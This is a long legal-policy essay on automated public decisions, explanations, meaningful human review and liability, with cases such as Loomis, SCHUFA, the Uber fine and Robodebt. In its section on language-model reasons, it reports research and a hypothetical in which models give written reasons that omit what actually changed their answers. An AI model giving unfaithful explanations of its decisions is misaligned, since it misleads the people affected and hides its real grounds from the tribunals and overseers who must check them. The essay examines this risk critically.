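Where the question is how much of a hearing one person should get, American courts use a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that the government should have given him a hearing first. The Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and how much further safeguards would probably help;
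3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. A hearing after the benefits stopped was enough, partly because anyone who won it would receive full back payment.

Suppose that Joan's agency uses a complicated system instead of a three-line formula, and that an independent expert would charge £200,000 to find out how it treats back pay. The agency has overcharged Joan £650 and will overcharge her another £25 a week, but no court would order a £200,000 inspection for that. Each of the other 1,999 carers would lose for the same reason, although together they have paid £1.3 million too much.

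Citron thinks the test goes wrong here because it assumes that the cost of a safeguard recurs. That was true in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), where nine school pupils wanted full hearings before short suspensions. If they had won, schools would have had to pay for a hearing in every later case. An expert needs to find a software fault only once, and correcting it for everyone else costs almost nothing. A court should therefore weigh the £200,000 cost of the inspection against the benefit to everyone the system will assess. If each corrected case is worth £650, the inspection recovers its cost after 308 corrections.

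This is correct but incomplete, because an inspection may find nothing. If the chance of finding the fault is only one in ten, about 3,100 carers must be affected to justify the cost. The cost is also less fixed for a learned model, since the contractor may retrain it a month later and the expert may have to start again. Citron's correction also leaves the second factor circular, because a court has to estimate how often the system makes mistakes before deciding whether to order the inspection that would reveal them.

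Claimants can get around the problem by suing together, as adults with developmental disabilities did in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Idaho had cut many of their care budgets using a formula that officials at first refused to disclose, calling it a trade secret. When the claimants' lawyers eventually examined it, they found that the state had built it from data so poor that it had thrown out most of the records. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated due process. The state had to test it regularly, explain budget cuts properly, and ensure that people who could not challenge a budget alone had someone to help them. One inspection served the whole class, which is consistent with Citron's argument, but the case took years and depended on lawyers from a civil liberties group.

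Houston's school district rated teachers with software that compared their pupils' test results with the state average, and it could dismiss those who scored badly. The contractor kept its method secret even from the district, so neither the district nor the teachers could check that the scores were accurate, according to Education Week (2017). In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Smith described a tension between the secrecy of commercial algorithms and teachers' right to due process. He let the teachers' procedural claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. Correcting one score could also change other teachers' scores, which made the district reluctant to correct any.

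Smith did not order the contractor to reveal its algorithm. He reasoned that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and let the algorithm stay secret. The case settled before trial, so there was no final ruling. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor "willing or able to meet the constitutional due process standards". I think Smith was right to put the burden on the district, because it chose a system it could not check. Teachers should not lose their jobs because of terms the district accepted.

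### Three kinds of explanation

When courts and agencies promise an "explanation", they can mean several things. Joan's agency could describe the general logic of its system: "We average your earnings from payroll records and take off 50p for every pound above £100." It could list the factors behind her result: "Your earnings came to £4,160 over 26 weeks, including £1,300 paid on 3 March." Or it could offer a legal justification, which would have to show that the statute allowed it to count that £1,300.

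The general logic is accurate but doesn't reveal the mistake. Joan could find it from the factors if she knows or can find out how the law treats back pay. To write a proper justification, the agency would have had to check how the statute treats back pay, and so would have found the mistake itself. Software can produce the general logic and the factors just by recording its own steps, but not the justification, because even a perfect record of how the agency reached £780 contains no reason to think that Joan owes it.

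The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose developer kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's claim that this violated due process. He could check his questionnaire answers and the public records about him, but not how the tool weighed them. The court did require that judges receive written warnings with such scores, covering the secrecy of the method, its reliance on data about groups, and concerns that it might rate minority offenders as riskier than they were.

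Checking the inputs would help Joan if her employer had typed £1,300 instead of £130, but it would not help an offender whose answers were all correct and whose score gave far too much weight to his age. The warnings are meant to make a judge careful, but they give the offender nothing to dispute. Oddly, a teacher in Houston could demand to know more about a score than a man facing prison in Wisconsin could, though the Wisconsin score was only one of several things the judge considered.

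European law now requires more. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a woman known as CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit firm had told her only that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

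The court held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, because without one they cannot use their right to contest a fully automated decision. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which personal data the firm used. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A firm cannot avoid the duty by saying that its system is too complex. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the protected information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person should see. Austria's general rule against disclosing trade secrets was therefore incompatible with EU law.

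The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is sensible, but its usefulness depends largely on which change the firm or agency picks. Joan would know exactly what to dispute if she were told "If we had not counted the £1,300, your debt would be £130". Being told "If you had earned £60 a week less, you would owe nothing" would be useless to her, though just as true. The right also comes from data protection law, so it covers the system's use of her data but does not require the agency to show that the statute supports the result, for which Joan would need administrative law.

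### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can produce all three kinds of explanation in seconds, including a legal justification that cites the right sections of the statute. But it is hard to know whether the reasons in the letter are the ones that produced the result.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In the other cases, the models usually gave plausible arguments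 for the hinted answer.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would mislead Joan, because both models are well over a year old and planted hints in quiz questions are not benefit claims. But the experiment does show that fluent, relevant reasons can omit what changed the answer. Suppose Joan's file contains an old note by a caseworker who suspected her of hiding income. A model reads the whole file, refuses to waive her debt, and tells her in a letter that her savings are sufficient. If it would have granted the waiver without the note, the letter omits the real reason, and Joan will waste her appeal arguing about her savings.

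The risk depends on what the language model does. If a formula calculates the debt and the language model only turns the calculation into plain English, ordinary software can check every figure in the letter against the calculation. The letter could still contain an invented sentence, such as a claim that the agency considered hardship, but checking for such sentences is feasible. If a separate learned model produces the hardship score, the language model's explanation of the score is a guess unless it receives reliable information about that score. If the language model makes the decision itself, there may be no independent record of the reasons.

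How much an unfaithful explanation matters also depends on the legal question. A tribunal can recalculate Joan's debt from her payslips, so an unfaithful explanation of the debt wastes time but need not change the outcome. A refusal to waive the debt is different because its lawfulness depends partly on what the decision-maker took into account. If the model refused because of the neighbourhood Joan lives in, a well-written explanation about her savings could hide unlawful discrimination from both her and the tribunal.

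### Do officials do any better?

People also give reasons that aren't the real ones. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs, asked them to choose the more attractive face, and then secretly swapped the pictures. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. A caseworker who dislikes Joan's manner on the telephone may sincerely believe that she refused the waiver because of Joan's savings. Several people often work on an official letter, some of them only after the decision has been made.

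Courts know that officials can improve their reasons after making a decision. In *Ermakov* (1996), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a housing officer replace the reasons in his council's letter with quite different ones once the case had reached court. Courts hold the council to the reasons it gave and judge whether they are good enough, without trying to find out what the officer was thinking. They could hold an agency to a language model's reasons in the same way. If the letter relies on Joan's savings and a tribunal finds that she had set them aside for her brother's wheelchair ramp, the refusal fails, however the model actually reached it.

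That reply works only for bad reasons that appear in the letter. Omitted reasons are easier to detect when software makes the decision, because the agency can run it again. It can remove the old note from Joan's file, leave everything else the same, and see whether the result changes. If the model's answers vary, the agency can run each version 100 times and compare the totals. Nobody can make a caseworker forget a note and decide again. But a tribunal can question the caseworker under oath, and she may admit something or contradict herself. A model will answer questions too, but its answers are only further explanations that may not reflect how it reached the decision.

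The agency can repeat a decision only if it has kept the file as it stood that day and the exact version of the system. Good audit logs record these, along with the rules the system applied, its result, and anything a person changed. Citron found that the Colorado and Texas benefits systems kept no such history, so caseworkers could not check for mistakes. A log would show that Joan's £1,300 entered the calculation, on what date and from which employer. For a language-model agent, it could also show which documents the agent opened and which it did not.

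Joan cannot tell from a log whether the payroll records were accurate or whether the statute allowed the agency to count back pay. If the log includes the model's written reasoning, that reasoning may still not reflect how the model reached its decision. Agencies also usually control their own logs, so Joan may have to start an appeal before she can see hers. But the entry she needs is just a short list of the payments that make up the £4,160, and the agency could print it on the notice.

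## When human review is a decision and when it is a formality

An agency that can print Joan's payments on her notice can also show them to a caseworker before the notice goes out. The caseworker might spot the £1,300, find out what it was for and stop the mistake, or she might have 119 other files to clear that day and press "accept". The agency could say in both cases that a person had made the decision.

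Many laws restrict decisions that software makes alone but leave agencies much freer once a human takes part, so it matters whether the human actually decides. One test is whether the caseworker would have rejected a wrong recommendation. If she would have signed whatever the software recommended, her review was a formality.

### Article 22, phrase by phrase

The best-known of these laws is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree.

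Article 22 applies without anyone having to invoke it. Although it is worded as a "right not to be subject" to certain decisions, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in 2023 that it is a prohibition in principle, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. An agency could therefore breach it even if Joan had never heard of it.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection regulators say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture for a decision to fall outside the article. They expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. They reject a literal reading of "solely", which would let an agency escape the article by having someone click a button.

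"Automated processing" need not involve AI, so Joan's three-line formula counts. It can include profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health or performance at work. Joan's notice has "legal effects" because it cuts her allowance and creates a debt. The words "similarly significantly affects" extend the article to decisions that do not change a person's legal position but can harm them as much, such as an automatic refusal of online credit.

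Under Article 22's three exceptions, software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people have at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on the legal exception, which requires the authorising law to contain "suitable measures" to protect people. The regulation's preamble recommends human intervention in every case, but Article 22 doesn't list it for decisions authorised by law.

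### When a score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that Article 22 didn't cover its software because the software only produced a score and its clients made the actual decisions.

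In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the law firm TLT. The court also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's action counted as a decision, because SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not have to explain its method and the lender could not explain a method it didn't know. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores.

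The ruling could apply to the hardship model that gave Joan a score of 64, below the cut-off of 70. If caseworkers refuse a waiver to nearly everyone below the cut-off, the contractor's score may count as the decision, even though a caseworker signs the letter.

A caseworker who accepts nearly all of a model's recommendations may still be reviewing them carefully. Suppose the model is right 97 per cent of the time. A caseworker who catches every mistake will accept 97 per cent of the recommendations, and so will one who rejects 3 per cent at random. To tell them apart, the agency could give each of them 100 files in which it knows the recommendation is wrong, mixed in with their usual work. The careful caseworker would catch all 100 mistakes and the careless one about three.

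### Changes in Britain and the EU

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU. In February 2026 it replaced that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which Parliament had passed in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This makes it clearer than the old wording did that clicking to approve a decision without reading it should not count. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

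In other respects the new articles are looser. Organisations used to need a contract, legal authority or explicit consent before software alone could make a significant decision about someone. Now they generally need only the ordinary legal basis that any use of personal data requires, though Article 22B keeps tighter conditions for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Much of the protection now comes after the decision instead of before it, when Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

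The change matters less to Joan than to a loan applicant, because the Social Security Act already lets computers make benefit decisions. Article 22D may matter more to her in the long run, because it lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement. The minister could require proper reviews or declare that a quick glance is enough.

The European Commission proposed its own changes in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a package meant to cut businesses' compliance costs. The proposal would turn Article 22 into a list of circumstances in which fully automated decisions are allowed. It would also allow automation to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Lenders would gain more from this than benefits agencies,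 which rely on legislation rather than contracts.

These changes are not yet law. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They will next hold three-way talks with the European Parliament and the Commission, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks produce a new law.

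Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

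High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Joan's formula wouldn't count, because the Act doesn't treat software that only follows rules written by people as AI. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. In June the Council gave final approval to changes to the AI rules (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), so Article 14 will now apply to benefits systems from 2 December 2027.

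### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and on informing people about them. The authority found that Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts if it flagged possible fraud or if their customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated the accounts if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

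The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that the decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed against the fine. No court has given a final ruling yet.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that received the complaints, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disagrees, and told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out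 suspected fraud, so it understates how many drivers the system affected.

Article 22 is straightforward to apply if nobody looked at the drivers' cases. An earlier case in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was less clear. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the deactivation of several drivers it accused of fraud. In 2023 the court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

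The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the deactivations "should first have been reviewed by a human", as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The order matters because a driver who earns €150 a day and waits six days for a review loses €900, even if the reviewer restores the account. A later review may be enough for Joan, provided she can manage in the meantime, because the agency can repay her in full. The case for review before a decision takes effect is therefore strongest where nobody can make up for the loss afterwards.

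### Signing on a machine's advice

Even when a person clearly makes the decision, English law expects them to find out enough to make it properly. In 1976 the education secretary ordered Tameside council to go ahead with a plan to abolish its grammar schools, which the council's new leaders had promised voters they would keep. The House of Lords held that the order was unlawful. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

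This *Tameside* duty applies to an official who follows software's advice. If Joan's file shows a single payment of £1,300 and she usually earns £110 a week, the caseworker should ask what the payment was. But courts let officials decide how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable official would have asked so little. The duty also depends on what the official sees. If the screen shows only "average earnings: £160", nothing looks odd, and a court might find that the caseworker had no reason to ask.

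Sometimes the official should examine the software. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, in which an officer checked any match before the police acted on it. The court held that this check did not satisfy the force's equality duty, because the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges added that people make mistakes too, especially when identifying faces.

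California has written more detailed rules for employers, including public bodies. Under *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a human must corroborate its output, and they may not use output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. They must also tell the employee that they relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the result. In court, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

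Legislators weakened the human review requirement before passing the bill. In June, the bill still required an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). That version also expressly covered independent contractors, who include many ride-hailing drivers. The final version covers employees and lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that reviewers will need to examine personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews, but the law lists these only as examples of what a reviewer may use.

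The committee gave the example of a company whose cameras marked down its delivery drivers when other cars cut in front of them. A reviewer who checked a driver's safety scores would confirm the mistake, but one who watched the video would see the other car. Both would be using data behind the output, so both could claim to have corroborated it.

The fixed penalty is only $500 per violation. Suppose a proper review takes 40 minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour, or $40. The penalty alone makes the review worth doing only if the chance of being caught skipping it is more than 8 per cent. Other remedies, such as reinstatement and punitive damages, may be a stronger deterrent.

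### How well people review software

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed officials' freedom to disagree, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies require and, worse, that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. Green proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works and to get public approval before using the system.

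The experimental evidence is more mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew, with advice from either an algorithm or human experts. Two experiments involved members of the public (605 and 904 participants), and the third involved 1,345 civil servants. None showed that participants followed the algorithm more than they followed the experts.

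In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert. If so, their caution might fade. The experiments also don't show whether officials check advice properly, since people may defer too much to both algorithms and experts.

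In a 2025 study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow a system designed to discriminate as one designed to be fair. This is not surprising, because discrimination shows up only when someone compares results across many applicants. Even a conscientious caseworker who reviews one case at a time would miss it.

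Training may not solve the problem either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or over 12 minutes per case, and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted mistakes in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the rest. Good advice may have raised the other doctors' scores, so the gap does not measure automation bias alone.

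Evidence from a real public service is more favourable to human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software shows a risk score to staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect. For a time, a fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. The staff had spoken to the callers and could look up the families' records, which probably helped them notice when a score made no sense.

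These studies involve different tasks, and none tested officials who review benefit debts. But together they suggest that reviewers do better when they have their own information, and that a caseworker who sees only the software's summary of Joan's earnings has little chance of correcting it.

### Moral crumple zones

A poor review can also harm the reviewer, by making her what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but the reviewer protects the system's reputation by taking the blame.

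One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. But automation did most of the flying, so the pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude before they had to do it in an emergency.

Joan's caseworker could end up in the same position. If a tribunal overturns the notice, the agency can report that an employee missed the back pay. That would be true, but it would divert attention from the faulty formula and from the manager who set the caseworker's daily target. A caseworker who had an hour for Joan's file and spent it on her phone, however, would deserve some of the blame.

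### What a real review requires

To correct a mistake, a reviewer needs the information, time and competence to notice it, the authority to change the result, and freedom from any penalty for disagreeing. If any of these is missing, the wrong result is likely to stand. Australia's aged-care assessors, for example, may know that a classification is wrong but cannot replace it.

Competence can also decline as people rely on software. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. Other changes at the clinics might explain some of the fall. Still, a caseworker who hasn't calculated an award herself for three years may well struggle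 to spot a wrong one.

None of the rules described here expressly requires all five conditions:

| Condition | EU guidance on Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Employer must drop output that the reviewer rejects |
| Information | All relevant data | Enough to interpret the output | The system's own data may be enough |
| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
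| Competence | Yes | Yes, with training | Not mentioned |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not expressly |

None of the three includes time, although an agency can easily measure a reviewer's workload. Suppose Joan's caseworker knows the rules and can change any result, but has to clear 120 files in an eight-hour day, which leaves four minutes for each.

An average of four minutes per file may be enough to check the sums. Suppose the reviewer takes two minutes to open a file and read the list of payments, and 12 of the 120 files contain something odd, like Joan's £1,300. For each of those, she spends another ten minutes ringing the employer and six filling in a form to change the result. The 108 ordinary files take 216 minutes in total, and so do the 12 odd ones, which leaves 48 minutes of her eight hours for breaks.

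But the agency also has to decide whether to waive each debt. If it takes eight minutes to read a carer's bank statements and consider hardship, 120 files need another 960 minutes, or two working days. The caseworker doesn't have that time, so she accepts the software's recommendation on every waiver. She signs each file only once, but she has reviewed only the debt, so her approval of the waiver recommendation is a formality.

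Even the check on the sums could easily fail. If the screen hides the list of payments, she has no reason to ring anyone. It takes one click to agree but 16 extra minutes to disagree, so each correction puts her four files behind an even pace. If her manager publishes a weekly chart of the slowest staff, she has a strong incentive to assume the £1,300 is fine, even if nobody tells her to.

### The cost of doing it properly

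Meeting these conditions may use up most of the savings that justified the software. California's Chamber of Commerce raised a similar concern about SB 947, opposing it partly because of compliance costs, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). HR Dive reports that Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, complaining that its notification rules would apply to "even the most innocuous tools".

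The concern about time is serious. Suppose the agency sends 200,000 notices a year, and a caseworker without software would need 15 minutes for each, or 50,000 hours a year. Four-minute reviews of the software's work would take about 13,300 hours, saving about 36,700 hours. If caseworkers also considered hardship in every case, the average review would take 11.6 minutes, and the saving would fall by more than two-thirds, to about 11,300 hours.

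The agency could keep more of the saving by using its caseworkers' time selectively. It could write to carers before making a decision and ask whether repayment would cause hardship. If one in five said yes, considering those 40,000 cases would take about 5,300 hours. Checking the sums in all 200,000 cases would take another 12,000 hours, and the agency would still save about 32,700. Some carers in hardship would not reply, so the agency would need to follow up with those most likely to be affected. It should not let the software alone choose which files caseworkers review, because the software cannot flag mistakes it does not detect.

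If the agency can't manage even that, it should admit that the software decides. A token review is arguably worse than none. If a court accepts the caseworker's click as meaningful involvement, Joan loses the right under Article 22C to insist that a person look at her case, even though nobody has looked at it properly. The agency would also spend 13,300 hours a year on reviews that change very little, when it could use those hours to reopen the files of people who say their notices are wrong.

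## Who is legally responsible when an automated decision is wrong

Suppose the agency drops its four-minute reviews, and Joan's notice goes out with the back pay still included. She borrows £780 to pay the debt, which costs her £200 in interest and fees. A tribunal then cuts the debt to £130. The agency must refund £650, but it is much less clear whether anyone owes her the £200 or is legally responsible for the mistake.

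Private law has dealt with machines for longer than public law has, and it usually holds that whoever puts a machine to work is bound by what it does.

### Contracts made by machines

In the English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver took a ticket from a machine at the entrance to a car park and was later injured there. The ticket referred to conditions, posted inside, that excluded the company's liability for injuries. Lord Denning treated the machine as the company's standing offer, which the driver had accepted by driving in, so the conditions came too late to bind him. Denning said a customer "may protest to the machine, even swear at it", but could not change the terms. The contract was valid even though no employee knew about it, because the company had installed the machine to make contracts.

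American legislation applies the same idea to software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of the programs' actions or reviewed the terms. A federal statute passed in 2000 adds that a program's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to enact. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An optional clause bars the other party from relying on an action that this person could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that it was unexpected.

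Responsibility is harder to attribute when it depends on what someone knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange cut off its price data. B2C2's trading program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, using fallback prices that its programmer had set. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake B2C2 must have known about. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument by four to one. Because the program only followed its programmer's instructions, the majority considered what he knew and believed from when he wrote it until the trades took place. He had not expected anyone to trade at those prices by mistake, so the majority held that the trades were valid. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on discovering the trades. The majority's approach suits a fixed program,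 but a learned model may have no programmer who ever thought about the relevant prices.

A company is also responsible for what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A page on the airline's website said the opposite. The tribunal rejected the airline's attempt to blame the chatbot and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

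Air Canada lost because its chatbot was wrong, the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make it accurate, and Jake Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the tribunal's decision as a small step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially.

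Attributing the machine's actions to its operator is easy in cases like these because the operator chose the machine and the other party usually agreed to deal. It also tends to make the operator bear the loss, as when Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake. Joan never agreed to deal with the agency's software, and the software's mistake leaves her with a debt. A company can bind itself to almost any lawful bargain, but the agency can impose a debt only if a statute allows it, so the notice can be invalid even if it is the agency's own act.

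### Five kinds of responsibility

A wrong public decision can have at least five consequences, and they require different kinds of proof:

| Responsibility | Who can bear it | What someone must show |
|---|---|---|
| Invalidity | The public body | The decision was unlawful |
| Repayment | Whoever received the money, usually the public body | The money was not due |
| Damages | The state, an official or a contractor | Loss, and usually carelessness or knowing wrongdoing |
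| Discipline or prosecution | Mainly individuals | Misconduct, or a crime with the required state of mind |
| Political responsibility | Ministers and governments | Whatever persuades parliament or voters |

Joan can have the notice corrected and recover her £650 by showing that the statute did not allow the agency to count the back pay. She does not need to find out how the mistake happened. English law takes a similar approach to tax. In 1992 the House of Lords held that the Woolwich building society could recover tax it had paid under an unlawful demand, even though nobody had acted in bad faith.

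The £200 is harder to recover, because in England and Australia an unlawful decision does not by itself entitle anyone to damages. Joan could sue for negligence, but courts are reluctant to hold that an agency owes each claimant a duty of care when it applies a statute.

She could also allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that covers deliberate or reckless abuse of power. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) sets out what she would have to prove. An official must have acted unlawfully while purporting to carry out public duties, and must have known the act was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The official must also have intended to harm her, known harm was likely, or recklessly ignored the risk. Finally, the act must have caused her loss. If the head of the agency honestly believed the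 formula was lawful, this claim fails.

Political responsibility has no fixed standard of proof, so a minister may resign over a mistake that officials concealed or stay in office after causing one.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It spread a person's income from tax records evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to the benefits agency. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who did not give enough information received a debt.

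Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of A$26,000. He then loses his job and spends the other 13 fortnights on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, truthfully reporting no income. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. Averaging his earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce each benefit payment by A$400. He therefore appears to owe A$5,200, although he owes nothing.

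The software calculated the average correctly, but people wrongly chose to treat it as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. According to the Royal Commission into the scheme, whose report the court quotes at length, government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later said no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging.

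Automation let the government repeat the mistake for about 433,000 people, more than 8,000 a month. It unlawfully claimed they owed at least A$1.763 billion and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but each ruling applied only to the person who had appealed, and the scheme continued.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ended after Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government agreed to orders declaring the debt invalid, because averaged income alone could not show that she owed it. The government later promised to withdraw and refund other people's debts that rested only on averaging.

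#### From "should have known" to "knew"

Damages were much harder to get than refunds. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million, or less than A$300 each for about 394,000 people. He thought the negligence claims were weak and doubted that the government owed a duty of care. He said that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that there was little evidence they knew the scheme was unlawful. He added that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

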